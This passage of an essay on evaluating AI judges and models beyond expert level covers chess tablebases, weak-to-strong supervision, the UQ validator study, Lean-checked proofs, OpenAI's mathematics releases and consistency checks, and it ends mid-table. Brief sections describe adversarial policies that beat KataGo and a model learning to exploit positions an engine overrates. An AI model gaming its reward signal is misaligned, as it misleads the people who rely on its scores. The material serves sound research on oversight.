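*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks tend to be either difficult or realistic. Exam writers can make questions harder, but as models improve, the questions have to become more artificial and further from anything people need to know. Questions from real users are realistic, but they are often common and easy, and models soon answer nearly all of them. *UQ* instead collects questions that people have asked and nobody has answered, so it has no answer key.

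Constructed problems can be extremely hard but also very unrealistic. In the Tower of Hanoi, a maker can add disks until every model fails, but the 1,048,575-move solution for 20 disks has no practical use. Making the problems more realistic usually makes the answer key less reliable, because realistic questions bring in rare knowledge and unclear wording, so someone has to judge the answers. The planted errors are a compromise because they are artificial mistakes in real proofs.

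An unrealistic test can still be useful. An eye chart looks nothing like a road sign, but it helps predict who can read road signs because reading either one takes sharp vision. The committee needs to know whether its constructed problems require the same abilities as real research proofs, and it can partly test this on proofs that specialists have judged.

### Comparing rankings with an expert tier

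The committee could train five markers by different methods, score each on the constructed set and on the expert tier, and see whether the two tests put them in the same order. These scores are invented:

| Method | Constructed set | Rank | Expert tier | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 1 | 68% | 2 |
| B | 74% | 2 | 70% | 1 |
| C | 71% | 3 | 61% | 3 |
| D | 60% | 4 | 57% | 4 |
| E | 55% | 5 | 49% | 5 |

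Five methods make ten pairs. The two tests agree on which method is better in nine of them and disagree only about A and B. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank agreement, is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

tau = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8

A tau of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. If the constructed set were unrelated to the expert tier and every order were equally likely, tau would be at least 0.8 in 5 of the 120 possible orders, or about 4% of the time. One more disagreement would lower tau to 0.6, and a tau at least that high would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Five methods are therefore close to the minimum for this test.

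The disagreement about A and B may also be due to chance. With 400 proofs in the expert tier, the difference between 68% and 70% has a standard error of about three points if the two markers' mistakes are independent.

The committee should also train all five from the same starting model, so that they differ only in training method. If A is the largest model and E the smallest, almost any two tests will rank them similarly, because larger models tend to do better at most things.

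Splitting the expert tier by source of difficulty would also help. Suppose tau is 0.8 on proofs that are hard because of their length and 0 on proofs that are hard because they use an unfamiliar idea. The committee could then use the constructed set to choose methods that handle length, but would know not to rely on it for unfamiliar ideas.

Nie and colleagues ran a related check on procedures for judging answers. They compared the procedures on Humanity's Last Exam, then tried them on 30 questions from their own source that had known answers, and found that performance carried over. With only 30 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so this check could miss a fairly large drop in accuracy.

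Even perfect rank agreement would not show how accurate the methods are on the target problems. On research proofs that nobody can check, the five markers could rank in the same order as before but score only 54%, 53%, 52%, 51% and 50%. The committee would have chosen the best marker, but would have no good reason to trust its verdicts because they would be barely more accurate than a coin toss.

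The order could also reverse. B may have beaten A on the expert tier only because it had learned to predict the answers of the specialists who wrote the key. If so, it could fall behind A on a proof that depends on an idea those specialists lack.

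## Chess engines, proof checkers and other better-than-human sources of labels

To find out whether marker B has only learned to predict specialists' answers, the committee needs problems that it has the right answers to but specialists get wrong. Planted errors provide some, but they are artificial. In chess, such problems come up in ordinary games. Computers have played better than any human for about two decades and have worked out the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left.

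A model can learn from amateurs' labels of chess positions they understand, and then be tested on positions that even the best players misjudge. A chess engine supplies the answer key for this test, which human experts could not do.

### Why an oracle's labels can be trusted

An endgame tablebase lists the result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. Programs build it backward from the end of the game, which *Learning to Play* (2026) calls retrograde analysis:

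1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if the player has legal moves and all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

None of these steps depends on anyone's judgment of chess, so the table is exact unless the program has a bug. The correct moves can still look strange to people. The main limit is size, since a table for seven pieces takes more than 100 terabytes.

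A proof checker such as Lean has a similar guarantee. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, whatever mathematicians think of the result. But its labels are one-sided, because a claim with no accepted proof may be false, or may be true and hard to prove.

Engines such as Stockfish (for chess) and KataGo (for Go) are stronger than people and can evaluate any position, but they search only some of the possible continuations and estimate who is winning. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied human mistakes using tablebases instead of engines, partly because an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result. An engine's labels also depend on its settings. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) used Stockfish to evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds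 without clearing its memory between moves, which made its evaluations of the first few moves less accurate. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found that engines can even evaluate equivalent positions differently.

Some labels come from measurement. In CASP, a regular contest in predicting protein shapes, organizers choose proteins whose structures experimenters have measured but not yet published, then compare the predictions with the measurements. The results do not depend on anyone's opinion, but measurements have errors, and a protein in a crystal may not have quite the shape it has in a living cell.

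### The chess puzzles of 2023

Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments on weak-to-strong supervision included chess puzzles from Lichess, a chess website that finds them by running Stockfish on players' games. A model scored a point if it gave the best first move. Small models trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions, then labeled another 50,000 to train larger student models. The test had 5,000 puzzles. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

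The performance gap recovered (PGR) could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as student size increased, the opposite of the trend on language tasks.

Increasing model size in several small steps gave a higher performance gap recovered (PGR) than a single large step, especially for the largest students. The weak model supervised a slightly larger one, which then labeled new puzzles for a larger model, continuing through two intermediate sizes to the final student.

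GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher, so the models could already solve some puzzles. In some cases, students with much weaker supervisors did worse than a model of the same size with no puzzle training, which the PGR does not show.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved 96% of checkmate-in-two puzzles and 68% of puzzles that require a defensive move. The main chess experiment also drew its training and test puzzles at random from the same collection, so it did not test easy-to-hard generalization. Lichess puzzles have difficulty ratings that would allow such a test, and *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) includes chess puzzles for this purpose.

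### Later uses of engines

Later researchers have mostly used engines to measure playing strength or to check explanations. *Transcendence* (2024) trained models on human games and argues that such models can outperform the people they learn from. It rated the models by having them play Stockfish at three levels, with Lichess ratings of about 1550 to 2140. Those ratings are well below those of the best human players, so the test did not go beyond human level.

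*Trust Functions* (2026) applies a newer weak-to-strong method to chess puzzles. For each model, it reports the best accuracy from several ways of sampling answers, so the answer key influenced the results.

Two papers from October 2026 study human-readable explanations. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* had language models describe patterns in winning and losing positions. The better a set of patterns generalized, the more often its choice of the stronger of two continuations matched Stockfish's (correlation 0.66). In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, a model that explains its moves remained weaker than Leela, a neural-network engine, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words.

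*Deception Chess* describes an informal game that comes closer to testing oversight. One person played against the engine Komodo 12 with the help of three human advisers, two of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. After the game, an engine could measure how much each piece of bad advice had weakened the player's position. Still, none of these experiments trains a model on positions that amateurs label well and tests it on positions that grandmasters misjudge.

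### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested better-than-human knowledge by teaching it to people. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal activations for "concepts", patterns that separate the lines of play it chose from worse ones. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then removed about a quarter of the rest because activations from human games could account for them just as well.

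Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen later.

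The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

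The study had no control group that practiced without AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A more basic problem is that "correct" meant the move AlphaZero chose, so a grandmaster who learned one of its mistakes would have gained a point. A different engine could have checked the answer key. Even so, the study found problems that world champions usually got wrong and measured whether they improved, without needing a human expert to write the answers.

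### A test with chess endgames

A tablebase would avoid the uncertainty about AlphaZero's answers. Anderson and colleagues used one to find mistakes in positions with up to six pieces, taken from about 200 million amateur games and a million tournament games. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result the player could force, for example by turning a win into a draw. If β is the share of legal moves that are blunders, the rate at which players blundered roughly followed this formula:

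blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here c is how many times likelier a player is to choose any given safe move than any given blunder. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When 30% of the legal moves are blunders, the formula predicts that amateurs blunder 2.8% of the time. When 90% are blunders, it predicts 8.3% for tournament players. So there are positions that amateurs handle more reliably than experts handle others, which is what the design needs. (The amateurs had only three minutes for a whole game, so they would probably do better with more time.)

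The model's task could be to say whether White, moving first, can force checkmate. The experiment would have five steps:

1. Amateurs choose a few thousand positions they are sure about and label them. Most will be short wins or obvious draws. The amateurs work without the tablebase, since people facing target problems would have nothing to tell them which of their labels are reliable.
2. Researchers train the model on these labels and settle on a final version, again without the tablebase.
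3. They use the tablebase to find types of endgame with long wins, say more than 40 moves, along with draws that involve the same pieces.
4. Strong players judge a sample of each type, and the researchers keep the types that the players often misjudge.
5. The researchers draw 1,000 fresh positions of those types, half of them wins and half draws. A second group of strong players judges them too, and the tablebase supplies the key.

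The test needs fresh positions because the first group would score 0% on the positions it got wrong, while a model that guessed would score 50%. It also needs draws, because a model that always answered "win" would get every long win right.

The labels should come from amateurs, or from a model trained to predict their moves, rather than from a weakened engine. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that limiting how far ahead Stockfish searches does not make its moves more typical of weak players than of strong ones.

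Suppose the second group of strong players scores 65% and the model scored 55% before training. The researchers also train a copy of the model on tablebase labels for other hard positions, to see how well it could do with the best possible supervision. These are four invented outcomes:

| Trained on amateurs' labels | Trained on tablebase labels | Mistakes of the amateur-trained model | Likely explanation |
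|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | Few are mistakes that strong players make | It generalized beyond human level |
| 66% | 90% | Most are mistakes that strong players make | It learned to judge as strong players do |
| 55% | 90% | It favors the side with more pieces | It learned a shortcut that works for short wins |
| 56% | 57% | No clear pattern | It cannot judge these endgames with either set of labels |

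In the first case, training on the easy labels recovered 30 of a possible 35 points, or 86%. The model's score has a standard error of about one point, so luck could not explain its 20-point lead over the strong players. Amateurs would have trained a model more accurate than any expert they could have asked, and imitation of human judgment could not account for its score on these endgames.

The second outcome would be the most worrying for easy-to-hard methods, because the model could have learned to give better answers but the amateurs' labels led it to give human ones instead. We would learn little about the method from the fourth outcome, because even perfect labels hardly helped.

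### Where the model's skill came from

Success would be less impressive if the model had already learned from an oracle. Lichess publishes a large collection of positions with Stockfish's evaluations, and researchers have built training examples from it, as in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026). A language model trained on such material may know more about endgames than any person, and the amateurs' labels would then only draw out that knowledge, whereas no such material exists for the target problems.

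*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested models on positions reached by random legal moves, which are unlikely to appear in published games. This keeps a model from remembering a particular position, but the model can still apply general rules it learned from engine analysis. Training a model only on human games would help more, although strong players now study with engines.

Researchers could also change the rules of chess, for example by having knights jump three squares forward instead of two. Retrograde analysis would work just as well, and the model could not have read any published analysis of the new game. There would be no experts either, so strong players would need some weeks of practice before anyone could fairly claim that a model had outperformed them. Researchers should not let the model write and run programs, because it might build the tablebase itself.

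### Positions that engines misjudge

Engines can misjudge positions that people judge correctly. To find weaknesses in the Go engine KataGo, researchers trained another program to beat it. That program often won by surrounding a loop-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), one of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

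KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched deeply before each move. Chess engines have also failed on some positions. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that the strongest engines could not solve an endgame called Plaskett's Puzzle with a reasonable amount of computation.

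A test that used KataGo's evaluations as its answer key would mark correct answers wrong in these positions. The positions are rare in ordinary games, so they would hardly change an average score. They matter more when developers use an engine to reward a model during training, because the model may learn to seek out positions that the engine overrates.

Researchers can measure a chess engine's error rate with a tablebase, but only for positions with few pieces. To trust the engine on a full board, they have to apply the resemblance premise again and assume that the engine is about as reliable there.

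### Fixed rules and open questions

An endgame test can include problems that need long calculation or an unfamiliar idea. But its grading rule is fixed, like a constructed puzzle's, so it cannot include problems where the question itself is unclear, such as whether an experiment supports a conclusion.

Burns and colleagues got very different results across tasks with the same basic method. On their third task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Good results on language benchmarks and on small steps in chess did not carry over to this task, which is the closest of the three to open-ended judgment. Poor results in chess may not carry over either, since the largest students recovered more of the gap on language tasks than on chess puzzles.

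### What a checked proof has proved

Formal mathematics covers far more than chess, but Lean can check only that a proof establishes the statement as written, not that the statement means what its author intended.

Lean's whole numbers, for example, start at zero, and subtraction never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement that 5 is the only whole number n for which n − 5 = 0 is therefore true in ordinary arithmetic but false with Lean's whole numbers, because 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 also satisfy the equation. A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from such assumptions, so Lean will accept the proof.

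The endgame test has a similar problem. Under tournament rules, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. This rule turns some winning positions into draws. If the tablebase ignores the rule but the strong players apply it, some of their correct answers will count as mistakes.

For the Yang–Mills proof, a formal statement would have to define what a quantum field theory is. If the definition were too loose, a theory in which particles never interact might satisfy it, and Lean could accept a proof that has little to do with the physics. The committee could guard against this by having two groups write the statement independently and then prove the two versions equivalent. It could also check that known facts follow from the definitions and that known falsehoods do not. Both checks would require specialists, but they would read definitions instead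 of 1,147 pages of proof.

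## Unsolved questions whose answers are checked afterwards

All the tests described so far need the right answer before the model gives its own. Researchers can also ask a model an unsolved question and find out afterwards whether its answer is right. This tests the model on a real target problem, because the question has no label when the model answers it.

Checking answers afterwards works best when an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, it is much quicker to multiply 83 by 97 than to find the factors of 8,051. The advantage is often smaller for proofs. A single counterexample disproves a claim about every whole number, and checking it may take minutes. A proof of the claim has to rule out every counterexample, and checking that it does may mean following hundreds of pages.

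### Four ways to get the label

Computers can check some answers, either as formal proofs or by calculation. Each unsolved problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* comes with a program that can test a proposed solution. Epoch still waits for a mathematician to confirm a solution before adding it to the main score (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026).

Other answers have to be checked by experiment. If a model proposes a material that should conduct electricity without resistance, a laboratory can make the material and measure its resistance. If the sample shows resistance, the model may have been wrong or the sample may have been impure.

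Some answers become available with time. Researchers can check a forecast of next year's rainfall only once the year is over. If the forecast is a probability, one outcome is weak evidence of its accuracy, because a 70% chance of a wet year is compatible with a dry one. Researchers would need many such forecasts to judge the model.

Most other answers depend on expert review. For example, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Few answers get this much attention, so researchers have tried using models for the first round of review.

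### Five hundred questions without answers

For *UQ*, Nie and colleagues collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They began with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites. Rules about age, views and votes, such as a minimum age of two years, reduced these to 33,916.

GPT-4o then attempted each remaining question, and a second model, usually o4-mini, assessed the question and the attempt. A question stayed in only if it was clear, objective and answerable in principle, and if the second model estimated a 40% or lower chance that the attempt was correct and a 70% or lower chance that experts could solve the question. This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose the final 500, often by taking the most upvoted. About four-fifths are scientific, mainly mathematics and theoretical computer science. Another 35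 come from a science fiction site, where people ask for help with things like identifying a book from a half-remembered plot.

A question can stay listed as unanswered because nobody who knew the answer saw the question. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloging the problems, had marked them "open" because he did not know of a solution. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini similarly found a remark in a 1981 paper that had inadvertently solved another Erdős problem. Finding such answers is useful, but it tests a model's ability to search the literature, and the questions were never target problems.

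### Judging answers without a key

An oracle-free validator judges an answer without access to an answer key. The main one in *UQ* has a language model make three kinds of check:

1. Work out which question the answer would fit, and compare it with the real question.
2. Look for factual and logical errors.
3. Judge whether the answer is correct and complete.

In the version that Nie and colleagues applied to *UQ*, o3 runs each check three times, and an answer fails if any verdict is negative. They designed it to eliminate wrong answers before experts start reading, and did not expect it to prove that an answer is right.

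Measuring how well a validator works does require an answer key. Nie and colleagues used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam as a substitute, although its key contains many errors. Five models each answered 100 of the questions. In these results, precision is the share of passed answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that pass:

| Validator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
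|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% |
| o3, simple prompt | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, three rounds | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| o3, five rounds | 81.5% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three rounds, both must pass it | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% |

The percentages imply that about 65 of the 500 answers, or 13%, were correct. Rejecting every answer would therefore have been 87% accurate, better than any validator in the table, so precision is more informative than accuracy. Answers that passed the three-round o3 validator were more than twice as likely to be correct as answers in general, while those that passed Claude's simple prompt were hardly more likely to be correct than the rest. More rounds did not reliably help, since going from three to five lowered both precision and recall.

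Nie and colleagues built validators because they expected models to be better at judging answers to hard questions than at producing them. They found that as models improved, accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering. o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly but gave the right verdict on 65% of other models' answers. The two figures are hard to compare, because a verdict has only two options and most of the answers were wrong. The rise in precision from 13% to 31% is better evidence that o3 could recognize some correct answers.

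A model's answers and its verdicts can also conflict. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, give the example of a small model that was most likely to complete "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", but answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. They trained the model to make its verdicts agree with its answers, which raised the correlation between the two from 0.76 to 0.94 on questions about categories. But the model became slightly worse at separating correct statements from incorrect ones, so closing this kind of gap does not necessarily make a validator more accurate.

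### Favoring relatives and reordering models

Simple validators overrated answers from their own model or others from the same developer. Gemini favored its own answers, and OpenAI's models overrated one another's. Claude overrated answers from every model. The three-round o3 validator largely removed this bias on Humanity's Last Exam.

A biased validator may rank models in the wrong order. When Nie and colleagues compared six validators, the order changed erratically from one to another, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first under at least one. Only the strongest validator, three-round o3, agreed with the answer key. Choosing the validator that did best on the substitute means assuming that it is also the best on the target problems.

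### From 31% to 11%

Nie and colleagues then had eight models answer all 500 *UQ* questions. The three-round o3 validator passed 193 of the 4,000 answers, and these covered 144 different questions. By September 22, 2025, people had reviewed passed answers to 91 of those questions and accepted an answer to 10 of them, or 11%. (The best precision on Humanity's Last Exam, 40%, belonged to the validator that combined o3 with Gemini, so the right comparison is with o3's 31%.)

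The fall from 31% to 11% is too large to be chance, but it does not have to mean that the validator got worse. If fewer of the answers are correct to begin with, fewer of the passed ones will be too. Let s be the share of all answers that are correct, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that pass:

precision = rs / (rs + f(1 − s))

The published percentages imply that 71 answers passed on Humanity's Last Exam, and 22 of them were correct. The other 49 were among 432 wrong answers, so f is about 11.3%. With r at 34.4% and s at 12.9%, the formula gives the observed precision of 31%. If s drops to 4% and r and f stay the same, precision falls to 11%. An s of 4% is believable for *UQ* because it consists of questions that people had failed to answer.

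That calculation matches the precision but not the number of answers that passed. With those values, the validator would pass about 12% of all answers, or 490 of the 4,000, but it passed only 193. It must have been stricter on *UQ*, and we can't tell how this affected its ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones. If 11% of the 193 passed answers were correct, each of these explanations would fit:

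| Correct answers among all 4,000 | Recall | False-positive rate | Validator's ability on *UQ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 34% | 4.4% | Better than on the substitute |
| 4% | 13% | 4.5% | About the same, but stricter |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.8% | Almost none |

The last row is the least plausible, because it requires models to have solved 10% of a set of unsolved questions. Deciding between the other two rows would require counting the correct answers among the 3,807 that the validator rejected.

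The 11% is also uncertain. Nie and colleagues warn that wrong answers are overrepresented among those reviewed, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. If every unreviewed question had a correct answer among those that passed, the share would be 63 of 144, or 44%. If none did, it would be 7%. The true precision could be as high as it was on Humanity's Last Exam, but only if about two-thirds of the unreviewed questions had correct answers.

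Reviewers found a weakness in the validator, o3. It had no way to look up references, and many wrong answers cited ones that do not exist. The models in this experiment are well over a year old, so newer validators may do much better, but anyone using one will still need to know what fraction of the answers it is given are correct.

### Problems that Lean can label

A proof checker avoids most of these difficulties. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose them as especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, and gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours. The problems had to be stated in Lean before any model started. An existing collection supplied 50 of the statements, and AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom later reviewed to confirm that they matched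 the original problems.

In the first official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more when Epoch gave it further attempts with larger budgets. The official run cost roughly $20,000, and all of Astra's attempts, including that run, cost over $220,000.

A Lean proof that passes is very unlikely to be wrong if the statement is right, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have found a correct argument and run out of money before translating it into Lean. The proof about points one unit apart took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that the Lean library did not yet contain. Astra's score of 3% may therefore understate how often it can find a correct proof.

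By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Bloom chose the problems before that release, so OpenAI could not have picked them to suit its model. However, OpenAI did not follow the benchmark's limits on time and money, so its solutions don't count toward any model's score.

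### What happened to the 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model formalized every argument in Lean. The October release was much larger, but only about 42% of its main results had Lean versions. For a formalized result, reviewers mainly need to check that the Lean statement means what the manuscript claims. For the rest, they have to check the argument itself, and OpenAI warned that some of these results could contain errors.

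OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company credited an internal audit with finding the flaws. Infobae, writing in late November, credits outside experts and reports that some of the corrected manuscripts had contained faults that invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without a Lean version.

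Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but the error rate could be higher than 0.4% because many of them may not have had a careful reader outside OpenAI. The manuscripts are also difficult to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favorite problems unintelligible. When asked about the release for the same article, GPT-5.6 Sol called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". The model was acting as an oracle-free validator, and its verdict needs checking as much as the manuscript does.

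Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered only seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. He expected the community to take time to accept the results.

The Lean proofs don't show how accurate the other results are. Suppose 10 of 100 results are false, and OpenAI formalizes 42 of the 100 in Lean. Lean cannot accept a proof of a false statement, so all 10 false results are among the other 58. The error rate among those 58 is about 17%, compared with 10% for the whole set.

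### Which answers get checked

Experts usually choose what to read, and they may start with short proofs or plausible answers. Suppose the committee's marker gives verdicts on 200 short proofs and 800 long ones, and 95% of its verdicts on the short proofs and 60% of those on the long ones are correct. If specialists check only the short proofs, they will report an accuracy of 95%, but the marker's accuracy on all 1,000 is 67%.

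Selection can also make answers look worse than they are, as it probably did in *UQ*. Suppose half of 100 answers are correct, and reviewers settle 80% of the wrong ones but only 20% of the correct ones. They label 40 answers wrong and 10 correct, so only 20% of the labeled answers are correct.

Developers also choose which answers to release before anyone else sees them. OpenAI said that each of its ten August results had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. For the October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The published manuscripts cover 372 problems, or about 9% of the total. Even if every manuscript is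 correct, that would not show that the model can solve most open problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve as well. *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids this selection because Epoch settled the list of problems beforehand and reported the failures too.

### Checking a random sample

Choosing which answers to check at random avoids the selection problem. In *UQ*, experts could check all 193 answers the validator passed and a random 400 of those it rejected. Among the 400, they should find about four correct answers if the validator kept its original recall of 34%, or about 15 if its recall fell to 13%. At two hours per answer, the 400 checks would take 800 hours, almost all of it spent on reading wrong answers.

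The committee could use the unformalized OpenAI manuscripts in the same way. It would first record its marker's verdict on every manuscript, then draw some at random for specialists to check. It should draw whole groups of related manuscripts, because one mistake can affect several of them, as the sign error did. If about 58% of the 372 groups have no Lean proof, there are about 216 to draw from. At 40 hours per group, checking 30 groups would take 1,200 hours, and checking all 216 would take one person more than four years.

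If the marker is right about 27 of the 30 groups, its accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. The specialists would also have to come from many fields, since few mathematicians could check results in both number theory and theoretical computer science.

If reviewers can't settle a group, the committee should keep it in the sample and report it separately, as it would a disputed proof. Replacing it with an easier group, as reviewers will be tempted to do, would bring back the selection problem. More time or a Lean proof might settle some of the unsettled groups. Until then, the committee will have a random sample of research proofs without labels for the ones its specialists cannot judge.

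## Agreement and consistency as evidence without labels

Even when specialists cannot tell whether a proof is valid, the committee can test whether its marker's verdicts are consistent. Renaming the variables in a proof doesn't affect its validity, so a marker that passes the original and fails the renamed copy has made a mistake on one of them. If the marker passes a proof of some statement and also a proof that the statement is false, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. The committee can find such mistakes without following either proof. It can also ask several markers about the same proofs and see how often they agree.

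### Looking for contradictions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for contradictions in three kinds of judgment that people find hard to check. They showed the chess engine Leela pairs of positions that must have the same value, such as a board without pawns and the same board rotated. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast future events, and asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant suspects bail.

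| Task and model | Rule | Share of cases that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Leela | Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns leaves the evaluation unchanged | 0.6% |
| Chess, Leela | Playing the move Leela recommends leaves the evaluation unchanged | 0.2% |
| Chess, Leela | Playing the only legal move leaves the evaluation unchanged | 0.05% |
| Forecasts, GPT-4 | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 10.9% |
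| Forecasts, GPT-4 | Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 12.5% |
| Forecasts, GPT-4 | Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 16.0% |
| Forecasts, GPT-4 | Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% |
| Bail, GPT-3.5 | A worse criminal record never turns a refusal into bail | 5% |

These rates are not directly comparable because each rule has its own threshold. In chess, two evaluations had to differ by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). For the first two forecasting rules, the probabilities had to be off by more than 20 percentage points. The measure for Bayes' rule takes a square root, so a mismatch of just over four points was enough to count, which explains part of the 58.8%.

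Contradictions were rare in Leela's evaluations of randomly chosen positions, but a search algorithm that looked for them found up to nine times as many large ones. Fluri and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact seldom changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily changed half of its "no violation" predictions. A low rate of contradictions on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence about cases chosen to cause trouble.

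A contradiction proves that the model has made an error, but consistent answers can all be wrong. Suppose the committee gives its marker 1,000 proofs and a renamed copy of each, and the two verdicts differ for 100 of the pairs. Each of those pairs contains exactly one mistake, so at least 100 of the 2,000 verdicts, or 5%, are wrong. In each of the other 900 pairs, the verdicts are either both right or both wrong, so the marker's error rate could be anything from 5% to 95%.

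Using more kinds of check rules out more bad markers. A marker that passes every proof would be consistent across renamed copies of the same proof, but checking it on proofs of a statement and its negation would expose it, because it would pass both. A marker with a coherent but false theory is much harder to catch. For example, a physicist in 1880 could have answered many questions about the aether without contradicting himself, even though the aether does not exist.

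### Consistent forecasters and accurate ones

Consistency could still help show which models are more accurate, if more consistent models also tend to make fewer mistakes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using questions about events whose outcomes were available to them but not to the models.

They measured a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by trading against it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election and will trade at those prices. A gambler can sell it a $1 ticket on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).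 Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The correlations between inconsistency and the Brier score depended heavily on the check:

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
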